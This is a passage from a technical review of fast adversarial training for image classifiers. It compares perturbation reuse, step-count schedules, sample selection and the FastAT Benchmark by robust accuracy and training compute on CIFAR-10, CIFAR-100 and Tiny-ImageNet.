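The small difference between an image's own perturbation and an unrelated one suggests that most of this storage is unnecessary. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) offers an explanation. FGSM-PGI does not undo cropping and flipping, so the gradients it accumulates come from a slightly different version of the image each time. They build up into a universal perturbation that works on all of these versions.

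In a test on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, perturbations that FGSM and PGD had computed for the original images lost much of their effect on augmented copies. The FGSM-PGI perturbations worked about equally well on the originals and the copies, and they were more effective than the other two on the copies.

If one perturbation can work for every version of an image, it may also work for many images. Pan and colleagues tried three ways of sharing perturbations in their method, FGSM-UAP. The first uses a single perturbation for the whole dataset, and the second uses one per class. The third uses a small extra network to select a perturbation from a fixed set based on each image's features, which requires an additional forward computation. Training updates the shared perturbations with each minibatch's gradients and keeps FGSM-PGI's consistency term. The table gives the best accuracy under AutoAttack,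 in per cent.

| Stored perturbations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 49.0 | 26.5 |
| One in total | 48.7 | 26.5 |
| One per class | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| Chosen by features (50 or 200) | 49.2 | 26.6 |

A single shared perturbation did almost as well as 50,000 separate ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the shared versions scored 18.1–18.6%, compared with 17.6% for FGSM-PGI. However, the 17.6% repeats the 2022 result, and the apparent gain may come from FGSM-UAP also averaging the network's weights during training.

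The step size probably explains why these results seem to conflict with ATTA's, where aligning each perturbation with its image added more than eight points. ATTA-1 moves each pixel value by about half the budget per epoch and relies on earlier steps for the rest, so a misaligned start leaves it with a weak attack. FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP take a full-sized step and use the consistency term to keep training stable, so they depend much less on the starting point.

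When images share perturbations, memory use depends on the number of perturbations instead of the number of images. Fifty CIFAR-10 perturbations take about 0.6 MB, a thousandth of what the full set takes. On ImageNet, a single perturbation would also take 0.6 MB, and one for each of the 1,000 classes would take 0.6 GB, or twice that with running totals. Pan and colleagues tested nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet, so it is still unknown whether a few shared perturbations are enough for ImageNet's larger and more varied photographs.

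## Varying the number of attack steps during training

Reusing stored perturbations spreads an attack over several epochs, but every image still gets the same number of new steps in each epoch, which wastes computation. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, so one step finds almost the same perturbation as ten. Later, one or two steps are still enough to make the network misclassify many images, and the remaining steps only push those images further into the region of a wrong class.

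The last steps of a long attack also add little. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of attack steps from 4 to 8 raised robust accuracy by 2.59 points, from 8 to 10 by another 0.75, and from 10 to 16 by another 0.51. The gain per extra step fell from about 0.65 points to less than 0.1.

### Two steps in every epoch

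The simplest way to reduce computation is to train with PGD-2 throughout. It takes three passes per minibatch and closes about two thirds of the gap in robust accuracy between FGSM-RS and PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

With so few steps, their size and starting point matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion started from the clean image and used steps of half the budget, so two steps in the same direction end exactly at the limit. When they kept this step size but started from a random point, robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. A pixel's perturbation that starts at −8/255 can then only reach 0, and even when both steps go in the same direction, perturbations end on average three quarters of the way to the limit. Two steps of the full 8/255 can reach the limit from any starting point, and using them brought robust accuracy back to 48.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that a poor step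 size also explains the low PGD-3 result in the paper that introduced YOPO.

PGD-2 can collapse at larger budgets, but the GradAlign penalty keeps it stable. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, PGD-2 with the penalty reached 29.8% robust accuracy, 3.4 points below PGD-10. On SVHN at 12/255, the penalty raised PGD-2's robust accuracy from 14.3% to 31.3%, compared with 38.3% for PGD-10. At 8/255, where PGD-2 doesn't collapse, the penalty did not help on either dataset.

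### Adding steps as training goes on

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides training into lessons numbered 0 to K. Lesson 0 uses clean images, and lesson l uses PGD with l steps of size ε/l. After each epoch, the program attacks a set of validation images with every number of steps up to l and counts the images that the model classifies correctly under all the attacks. When this count has not risen for ten epochs, the program restores the best weights and starts the next lesson. The last lesson was 7 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN.

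Suppose each of the eight CIFAR-10 lessons takes ten epochs, the fewest that the rule allows. Lesson l takes l + 1 passes per minibatch, so the passes per image come to

$$10\times(1+2+\dots+8)=360,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 80\times 8=640$$

for 80 epochs of constant PGD-7. The curriculum averages 3.5 attack steps and saves 44% of the passes, not counting the attacks on validation images. But waiting ten epochs before each new lesson uses up much of the saving. Wong and colleagues' accelerated PGD-7 run had a constant number of steps and lasted 40 epochs, which comes to only 320 passes.

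Cai and colleagues also found that networks lost robustness to attacks from earlier lessons. After lesson 7 on SVHN, a 50-layer network classified nearly all images correctly under PGD-6, but its accuracy under the same attack fell below 10% during lesson 9. The step size changes with every lesson, so the network may have adapted to the specific points each attack reaches, much as a collapsed network adapts to the length of the FGSM step. To prevent this loss of robustness, Cai and colleagues split each minibatch into equal shares and attacked them with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to l steps. This also halves the average number of steps, which would reduce the schedule above to 220 passes.

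The full method scored 69.3% on CIFAR-10 against a collection of attacks, 23 points more than the 46.2% from constant PGD-7 training, but it also rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels at test time. Without the rounding, the network trained on mixed minibatches scored 1.2%, and the plain curriculum scored 41.4%, less than constant training. The output of rounding is constant between jumps, which blocks gradients, so gradient masking probably explains much of the high score.

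### Measuring how well the attack has converged

The number of steps is an imprecise measure of an attack's strength, because ten steps may come close to the worst case for one image and stay far from it for another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring the strength for each image with the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If g is the gradient at the attacked image x + δ, it is

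$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\,(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g\;=\;\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

FOSC is the largest further increase in the loss predicted by a linear approximation at the current point. Moving every pixel value to its limit in the direction of its gradient would give a predicted increase of ε‖g‖₁ over the original image, where g is the gradient, and the current perturbation δ already accounts for δ·g of that. FOSC is zero if the gradient is zero or if every value is already at that limit. PGD computes g for its next step anyway, so the check adds little computation.

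Training stops attacking an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which itself falls from epoch to epoch:

$$c_t=\max\!\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100 in runs of 120 epochs, so the threshold was 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs, when almost every image got all ten steps.

FOSC tracked attack strength well. Across attacked test images grouped by FOSC, accuracy fell and loss rose steadily as FOSC approached zero. But FOSC also shrinks with the gradient, so an image that the network classifies very confidently can have a tiny gradient and meet the threshold before the attack has made any real progress.

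A simpler version of the idea is to begin with FGSM and switch to PGD. Wang and colleagues used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD-10 for the rest, and the final network was more robust than one trained on PGD-10 throughout. This schedule takes 20 × 2 + 100 × 11 = 1,140 passes per image, which is 14% fewer than the 1,320 for constant PGD-10 but more than the 960 for constant PGD-7. Using PGD-7 after the switch would reduce the total to 840. Halving the 960 passes would require 80 epochs of FGSM, but plain FGSM at 8/255 can collapse after about 20 epochs.

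Sources disagree on whether these curricula save time. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists shorter training among their benefits, but *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) points out that neither Cai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues reported faster training. The evidence for better accuracy is stronger. On a small eight-layer network, the falling threshold raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.0% to 42.4%. The gain in robustness shrank at smaller budgets, where the inner problem is easier to solve.

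### Stopping soon after the attack succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, let the network's own mistakes determine the number of steps. Their method, friendly adversarial training or FAT, attacks each image until the network misclassifies it, takes τ more steps and stops. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the number of steps for image i as

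$$t_i=\min\big\{\,t_i^{\text{first error}}+\tau,\;K\,\big\}$$

where K is the maximum. With τ = 0, an image that the network already gets wrong receives no attack at all.

Stopping the attack early was mainly meant to protect clean accuracy. A full-length attack can push images of one class deep among those of another, so the network has to assign different labels to very similar inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that PGD-20 heavily mixed two classes in the inner layers of a small network, while the early-stopped attack did not. As τ increased, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2.

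The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of FAT and the curricula on a wide 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, at a test budget of 8/255. C&W is a PGD attack whose loss is based on the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant PGD-7 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Curriculum (Cai and colleagues) | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
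| Falling FOSC threshold | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| FAT, trained at 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| FAT, trained at 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

At the usual perturbation budget for training, FAT gained two points of clean accuracy and kept the same robustness. Because its attack is gentler, FAT could also train at twice the test budget, which improved robustness instead of clean accuracy. With the TRADES objective at 8/255, FAT raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6%, while accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. None of these comparisons used AutoAttack.

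FAT saves fewer steps as training proceeds, because more images withstand the attack and each of those takes all K steps. The average number of steps is at least K times the robust accuracy on training images. If K is 10 and the network resists the attack on half of its training images, the average is at least five. Cheng and colleagues measured 95% robust accuracy on training images at the end of long PGD-10 training, and at that level early stopping would save less than 5% of the steps. Zhang and colleagues' counts of backward computations also rose over training, with small jumps when the learning rate dropped. Taking fewer steps saves time only if the program removes finished images from the minibatch, since a GPU otherwise keeps processing them.

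FAT therefore uses its longest attacks on the images that the network already handles best. In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue for using the longest attacks on boundary images, which the network classifies correctly until an attack changes them. They tested this on MNIST by sorting the images with a ten-step attack and then leaving one group at a time unattacked during training. Attacking every image with seven steps gave 90.6% robust accuracy. When boundary images were left unattacked, robust accuracy stayed below 40%. Compared with attacking every image, leaving images that the network misclassified even when clean unattacked raised robust accuracy by about a point, and doing the same for images that withstood the attack lowered it to 89.2%.

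Sorting images with a ten-step attack would cancel out the time saved, so BulletTrain estimates the groups from the network's outputs on clean images. Misclassified images get the fewest attack steps. Correctly classified images with the most confident predictions count as robust and get somewhat more, and the rest count as boundary images and get the most. The share counted as robust follows the network's recent robust accuracy. Hua and colleagues report that BulletTrain made TRADES training 2.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10, with no loss of clean or robust accuracy. TRADES already computes the clean outputs, so the sorting adds almost no computation there.

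### Choosing the number from a two-step attack

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts set one number of steps for all images and adjust it every epoch. They use a Frank–Wolfe attack, which takes weighted averages instead of adding steps:

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y)\big),\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{c}{c+k}$$

Here c is a constant greater than 1. The attack starts from zero with γ₀ = 1, so its first step is FGSM. Each later step moves part of the way towards the corner of the budget that the current gradient points to. The perturbation stays at the first corner unless the gradient changes sign for some pixel value, in which case the opposing steps partly cancel and its perturbation ends up strictly inside the budget.

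The distortion is the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by the longest possible length, ε√d. If a share s of the signs changes between the two steps, those values shrink to |1 − 2γ₁| times the budget, and the distortion is

$$\frac{\|\delta_2\|_2}{\epsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-4s\,\gamma_1(1-\gamma_1)}$$

Low distortion means that the gradient changes direction within the budget. This loss of local linearity accompanies catastrophic overfitting. In an FGSM run at 8/255, distortion and robust accuracy fell together around epoch 23. More than 30% of gradient signs changed in collapsed networks, compared with as few as 10% in robust ones. The two-step attack revealed the collapse even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images. Distortion under PGD is less informative because large steps with clipping push values to the limit regardless of whether the gradient changes direction.

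High distortion suggests that a longer attack would be wasted, because later gradients agree with the first and the attack ends close to the FGSM perturbation. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts proved that if the distortion after K steps is at least √(1 − η), the final perturbation is within √(K − 1)·√η of the FGSM one, measured in units of ε√d. For a distortion of 0.9, the bound is 0.44 at two steps. At ten steps it is 1.3, which is longer than any permitted perturbation, so the guarantee is weak for long attacks.

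FW-Adapt measures the average distortion of two-step attacks on the first few minibatches of each epoch. If it is above a threshold r, the rest of the epoch uses half as many steps as the previous epoch, rounded down but never below one. Otherwise it uses two more, up to a maximum. A run at one step therefore goes to three when distortion is no longer above r, and returns to one when distortion rises above r again.

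The table shows results after 30 epochs of training at 8/255, starting from a normally trained network. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack and given in per cent, and time is in minutes. The average step counts for FW-Adapt are estimated from its CIFAR-10 training time, since each extra PGD step added about 4.3 minutes.

| Training | Average steps | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 time |
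|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 36.0 | 11.1 | 16.5 | 11.0 |
| PGD-2 | 2 | 44.1 | 15.3 | 22.0 | 15.3 |
| PGD-5 | 5 | 45.5 | 28.3 | – | – |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 45.4 | 49.8 | 23.1 | 49.8 |
| FW-Adapt, lower r | about 1.1 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| FW-Adapt, higher r | about 2.4 | 45.1 | 16.9 | 21.6 | 15.1 |

With the higher threshold on CIFAR-10, FW-Adapt nearly matched PGD-10 in a third of the time. But PGD-2 came within a point of FW-Adapt in slightly less time, and on CIFAR-100 PGD-2 was slightly better in the same time. FW-Adapt's lead over FGSM-RS is also less impressive because FGSM-RS scored higher in other studies, at about 43% on CIFAR-10. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 thresholds and reported those with the best trade-offs.

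Adapting the number of steps helped more at 16/255, where two steps are often too few. FW-Adapt reached 29.6% under PGD-50 in 22.4 minutes, a training time that corresponds to about 3.7 steps on average. PGD-2 reached 24.8% in 15.2 minutes, and PGD-5 reached 30.6% in 28.2 minutes.

### Attacking only some of the images

Training can also run a full-length attack on only a few images. If a share ρ of each minibatch gets K steps, the minibatch takes about ρK + 1 passes. Attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps therefore takes 3.5 passes, compared with 11 for attacking all of them. This is slightly more than the 3 passes needed to run PGD-2 on every image.

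*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) uses a simple attack to find the training images most prone to attack, then applies adversarial training to those and ordinary training to the rest. The paper reports comparable robustness and training that is 2 to 3.5 times as fast. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) trains only on a subset of the data. Both methods leave the attack unchanged, so they can work with objectives and budgets for which FGSM is unsuitable.

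In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) selected which images to attack in each minibatch, favouring those with a small margin, the difference between the score of the true class and the highest other score. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacking a quarter of each minibatch with PGD-10. Its accuracy under PGD-40 was 40.3%, compared with 38.0% when every image was attacked and 30.2% when the quarter was chosen at random.

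These results call for caution because the attack was probably weak. The ordinary network in the same comparison kept 11.6% accuracy under it, whereas ordinary networks usually score zero at 8/255. Attacking only a random quarter of the images also lowered clean accuracy to 71.3%, from 78.7% with full PGD training, although attacking fewer images normally raises it. Training time fell less than the number of passes would suggest, from 255.6 minutes to 198.5. This makes training 1.3 times as fast, though Ye and colleagues describe it as nearly a twofold reduction.

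A large margin doesn't guarantee that an image is safe, because the network's outputs may change sharply nearby. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, therefore compare the outputs f for an image x and an augmented copy x̃:

$$s(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2+\eta}$$

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They attack the 20–30% of each minibatch with the highest scores. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they report robustness equal to or better than that of other methods, and the shortest training time among the adversarial methods they timed.

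The theoretical argument is that s(x) never exceeds the network's greatest sensitivity in a neighbourhood that contains both images. But the augmentations include flips, shifts and erased patches, which change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the neighbourhood must be much larger than the attacker's budget. A high score may therefore reflect sensitivity to flips more than to small perturbations.

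It may be better to leave some images out of training altogether. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, half chosen at random and half because networks had misclassified them most often during training. Dropping the often-misclassified half after epoch 100 of 200 improved robustness, which fits Hua and colleagues' finding that attacks on misclassified images are unnecessary. It also cut the time for the last 100 epochs from about 10 hours to 5, saving a quarter of the full 20-hour run.

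## Comparing methods at equal compute

Most of the speed-ups described so far come from experiments that changed the network, schedule or hardware along with the attack. Jia and colleagues objected in 2023 that fast methods use inconsistent training settings and different amounts of training compute. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a slightly different weight decay (the penalty on large weights) can lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. That could outweigh the gain from a new method, since the gap between FGSM-RS and PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about five points.

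Researchers can make a comparison fairer by giving every method the same number of epochs or the same training time, or by measuring how long each takes to reach a chosen accuracy. Which method does best can depend on which of these they use.

### Epochs, minutes and targets

Wong and colleagues searched for the fewest epochs each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and also trained each method on a longer schedule. All runs used the same network, the same type of GPU, a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic. The table lists passes per image, calculated as the number of epochs times the passes per minibatch.

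| Training | Passes to reach 45% | Minutes to reach 45% | Passes, longer run | Minutes, longer run | Robust accuracy, longer run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 80 | 17.5 | 320 | 68.8 | 50.7 |
| Free-8 | 80 | 17.4 | 96 | 20.9 | 46.2 |
| FGSM-RS | 30 | 6.3 | 60 | 12.2 | 46.1 |

The differences in training time come almost entirely from the number of passes over the training images. PGD-7 reached the target in 10 epochs of eight passes each, Free-8 in 80 epochs of one pass, and FGSM-RS in 15 epochs of two. FGSM-RS therefore needed 37.5% as many passes as either of the other methods and took 36% as long. Across all six runs, one pass took between 12.2 and 13.1 seconds.

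FGSM-RS was the first to reach 45% robust accuracy. It passed 46% in 12 minutes, while PGD-7 and Free-8 both took about 17.5 minutes to reach 45%. If training had to stop at 17.5 minutes, FGSM-RS would probably be ahead by about a point. On the longer schedules, PGD-7 was 4.5 points more robust than either of the others.

The 45% target favoured FGSM-RS. It was a natural choice because earlier work had reached about that level, but PGD-7 would have been the only method to reach a target of 50%. The times also leave out the search for training settings, in which Wong and colleagues ran each method repeatedly with different numbers of epochs and tuned the maximum learning rate separately for each.

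Comparing methods at equal epochs favours those that use the most computation per epoch. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, PGD-10 was the most robust and FGSM-RS the least, but PGD-10 took 330 passes per image, compared with 90 for PGD-2 and 60 for FGSM-RS. The best number of attack steps also depends on the computation available. PGD-2 scored 48.4% after its 90 passes, while Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 run had reached only about 45% after 80, on a similar network and under an equally long attack. In 80 passes, PGD-7 can visit each image only ten times.

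The bias can also disadvantage a method that does little computation per epoch. On ImageNet at 4/255, Wong and colleagues gave free adversarial training the same 15 epochs as FGSM-RS, and it scored 22.2%. When they doubled its epochs to match the computation of FGSM-RS, it scored 27.1%, compared with 30.2% for FGSM-RS. They cautioned that they had not tuned the fast schedule for free training. Free training reached 31.1% on its own, much longer schedule.

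### The FastAT Benchmark

In April 2026, Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark, which compares over twenty methods in one codebase. They reimplemented each method and trained it for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, minibatch size and data augmentation. They used 18-layer residual networks and no extra training images, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. After training, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 on a small validation set.

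The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent, training time in minutes and peak GPU memory in gigabytes. "PGD, averaged" is multi-step training with weight averaging.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | Memory | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.1 | 32 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 135 | 4.6 |
| Free | 44.3 | 33 | 1.4 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 138 | 4.6 |
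| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 32 | 1.4 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 136 | 4.6 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 94 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 599 | 6.8 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 | 44 | 2.5 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 187 | 18.6 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 43 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 191 | 4.6 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 116 | 1.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 476 | 4.5 |
| PGD, averaged | 50.5 | 117 | 1.4 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 476 | 4.6 |

N-FGSM is better than FGSM-RS because it scores 2.5 to 4.7 points higher with the same time and memory. LIET and FGSM-PGI are even more robust but take about a third longer than N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI also stores perturbations for every training image, which takes an extra 14 GB on Tiny-ImageNet.

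GradAlign uses a single attack step, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than multi-step training and was less robust than averaged PGD. The number of attack steps is therefore a poor indicator of a method's training time.

Pan and Yao also identified five methods on CIFAR-10 that no other method beat on both AutoAttack accuracy and time. The fastest was FGSM-RS-CS, a 2023 variant of FGSM-RS designed to make training converge more smoothly. It reached 48.6% in 30 minutes, and on CIFAR-100 it came within 0.7 points of averaged PGD in 27% of the time.

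Such a list can give too much weight to tiny differences in time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it includes plain FGSM and FGSM-RS only because they finished less than 1% sooner than N-FGSM, which scored 3.9 points higher than plain FGSM and 2.5 points higher than FGSM-RS.

### Which PGD counts as the baseline

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less compute. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM beats plain PGD by 3.4 points and LIET beats it by 5.7. But weight averaging raises PGD's robust accuracy from 44.3% to 50.5%, which puts it 2.7 points ahead of N-FGSM and 0.5 ahead of LIET.

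The right baseline depends on whether the single-step networks used averaging. Pan and Yao write that every method used it, but they list PGD both with and without it. Their memory measurements suggest that plain PGD was the only exception. It used 0.08 to 0.09 GB less than averaged PGD on all three datasets, and no other method used as little. Averaging keeps an extra copy of the network's weights, which would explain why the difference stays the same when the images get larger. If so, comparing LIET with plain PGD gives only LIET the benefit of averaging.

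An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers shows how much the plain baseline's accuracy can vary. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), which introduced LIET, used the same type of network and also trained for 100 epochs. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | 2025, at 8/255 | 2026, at 8/255 | 2025, at 16/255 |
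|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| FGSM-RS | 42.8 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| Free | 47.4 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 48.0 | 47.8 | 22.5 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 48.0 | 15.4 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.7 | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| PGD | 48.7 | 44.3 | 20.1 |
| PGD, averaged | 50.3 | 50.5 | 25.1 |

At 8/255, six of the nine results agree to within about 0.3 points. Plain PGD's score fell by 4.4 points from 2025 to 2026, while N-FGSM's hardly changed, so N-FGSM went from slightly worse than plain PGD to clearly better. Neither plain PGD run used averaging, so some other setting must have changed.

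The comparison with averaged PGD is much steadier. Averaged PGD beat N-FGSM by 2.3 points in 2025 and 2.7 in 2026. *SORA*, whose experiments follow Wong and colleagues' training set-up, found a similar lead of 2.2 points for PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the three leads were 1.5, 2.0 and 1.1 points. When both methods get the same treatment, training with about ten attack steps scores one to three points higher than training with one step and large noise.

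LIET comes closer to averaged PGD than N-FGSM does, but whether it matches averaged PGD depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET leads by 56.0% to 54.2% under a 50-step PGD attack but trails by 50.0% to 50.5% under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

LIET also loses clean accuracy, which a ranking by robust accuracy alone doesn't show. In the benchmark it scored 80.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.4% for averaged PGD. On CIFAR-100 the clean scores were 50.5% and 57.6%, even though LIET came within 0.3 points of averaged PGD's robust accuracy.

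### Where the ranking stops holding

The FastAT Benchmark tests each method on one network per dataset and at one perturbation budget. The last column of the table above shows how much a larger budget can change the results. FGSM-PGI is among the best methods at 8/255 but collapses at 16/255, as do FGSM-RS and free training. At 16/255, N-FGSM drops to 22.5% but stays robust, and LIET performs about as well as averaged PGD.

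A wider network can have the same effect. In single runs on CIFAR-100 with a wide 28-layer network, the 2025 paper reports 27.3% for LIET and 27.2% for N-FGSM at 8/255, but only 1.5% for FGSM-PGI. FGSM-PGI showed no sign of this failure on the smaller network, where its three runs in the FastAT Benchmark differed by only a fraction of a point.

Multi-step training's lead also varies greatly between datasets. On TissueMNIST, *SORA* reports 48.6% under AutoAttack for PGD-10 and 48.2% for N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, PGD-10 scored 50.7%, while the best fast method with the same network scored 35.5%. *SORA* warns that researchers who keep tuning their methods on the same few datasets can overfit to the test images, even with a separate validation set. All three datasets in the FastAT Benchmark are standard ones on which researchers developed these methods.

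Using common settings does not guarantee fairness either, because one method may benefit more than another from the same addition. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method uses them, but the benchmark measures the effect of averaging only for PGD. The strength of a method's own penalty also affects the comparison. NuAT scored 19.6% on Tiny-ImageNet in the 2025 comparison and 10.2% in the 2026 benchmark, a difference larger than the gap between FGSM-RS and averaged PGD.

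The FastAT Benchmark omits PGD-2, a natural rival to single-step methods, and other studies report conflicting results for it. PGD-2 clearly beat FGSM-RS in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10. In *SORA*, with one 18-layer network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.3%, slightly below FGSM-RS (42.5%) and well below N-FGSM (44.0%), though it had the highest clean accuracy of the three. Differences in the attack's step size and starting point, which strongly affect PGD-2, may explain the conflict.

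### Saved checkpoints can hide a collapse

Pan and Yao report 37.3% robust accuracy for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, with hardly any variation between runs, although plain FGSM normally falls to zero robust accuracy after this much training. Its clean accuracy in the benchmark is 69.2%, and both figures are close to those of Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM run. The benchmark's networks were probably also saved just before a collapse, since the selection rule picks the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

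Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible in practice, and the check takes little computation. But the resulting score measures how robust a network became before it collapsed, and does not show whether the method is stable. The reported training time also covers all 100 epochs, including those after the collapse, which contributed nothing to the saved network.

FGSM-RS shows how much this can matter. With a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it scored 43.1% in the FastAT Benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. In *SORA*, it scored 14.2% with the same type of network, with a standard deviation of 20.0 points, which is consistent with one run at about 42.5% and two at zero. Using an earlier checkpoint would probably have prevented both zeros, as it seems to have done in the benchmark.

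The selection rule can also pick a network that has already collapsed. In the 2025 comparison, which used the same rule, plain FGSM networks scored 38.7% under PGD-10 on test images but 0.0% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was 91.0%, far too high for a robust network trained at this budget. Ten attack steps were too few to expose the collapse, so the rule selected these networks over earlier ones that were robust.

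ELLE may have had the same problem in the FastAT Benchmark. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, it averaged 47.2% accuracy under PGD-50 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. If two of the runs gave similar results, they scored about 47% under AutoAttack and the third about 3%. The third would still have scored about 37% under PGD-50, which therefore would not have revealed the failure.

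### How many seeds are enough

Three runs are enough to compare the average accuracy of stable methods. The AutoAttack scores of LIET, FGSM-PGI and averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less, so averaged PGD's half-point lead over LIET is probably real. LIET's 0.1-point leads over FGSM-PGI, and over averaged PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, could easily be due to chance.

Three runs say much less about whether a method will collapse. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is

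$$(1-p)^n$$

For n = 3, the chance of seeing no collapse stays above 5% until the failure rate p exceeds 63%. A method could therefore fail in more than half of all runs and still look stable in a three-seed benchmark. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% at 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a collapse. With N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, those runs would take about 16 hours on the hardware Pan and Yao used.

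### What a compute-matched test would need

The FastAT Benchmark compares methods at equal epochs and also reports training time, but it does not show how well multi-step training would do in the time the fast methods take. On CIFAR-10, LIET takes 43 minutes, enough time for about 37 epochs of averaged PGD, and N-FGSM takes 32 minutes, enough for about 28. PGD might lose little from such a cut. Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD-7 run reached 50.7% accuracy under PGD, and Cheng and colleagues' PGD-10 networks were more robust a quarter of the way through training than at the end. If 37 epochs were enough, LIET would lose its advantage on CIFAR-10.

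A proper test would set several compute limits, for example 60, 120, 240 and 480 passes per image, and choose the split between epochs and attack steps separately for each method. The learning-rate schedule would have to match the length of each run, because a 100-epoch schedule cut off at epoch 37 ends while the learning rate is still high. The test should include PGD with two, three and five steps, since the best number of steps probably rises with the compute limit.

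Counting passes is not enough to measure compute. In the 2025 comparison, GradAlign needed an estimated 1.5 times as many arithmetic operations as FGSM-RS but took 3.1 times as long to train. LIET's estimate was almost the same as that of FGSM-RS, but training took 36% longer. This may be partly because the estimate seems to leave out computing the network's outputs on clean images, which LIET's loss needs. The paper also attributes such differences to the time spent updating weights and the memory needed for intermediate results.

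Relative training times also vary between studies. PGD took 4.8 times as long as FGSM-RS in the 2025 comparison and 3.7 times as long in the 2026 benchmark. The fairest approach is to time every method on the same machine and also report the number of passes, so that other groups can estimate the training time on their own machines.

Tuning should count towards the compute limit. Each method could have the same number of trial runs, with settings chosen on validation images and then kept fixed for a dataset not used to develop the method. *SORA* gave many baselines at least as much tuning time as its own method, which is fair to the baselines but doesn't show how much tuning a new user would need. PGD training needs fewer trial runs, an advantage that a comparison of single training runs leaves out.

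Every method should also be tested with and without weight averaging. The results should include clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy for both the final network and the best checkpoint, and the score of every seed. From the individual scores, a reader could see that an average of 14.2% came from one robust network and two that had failed.

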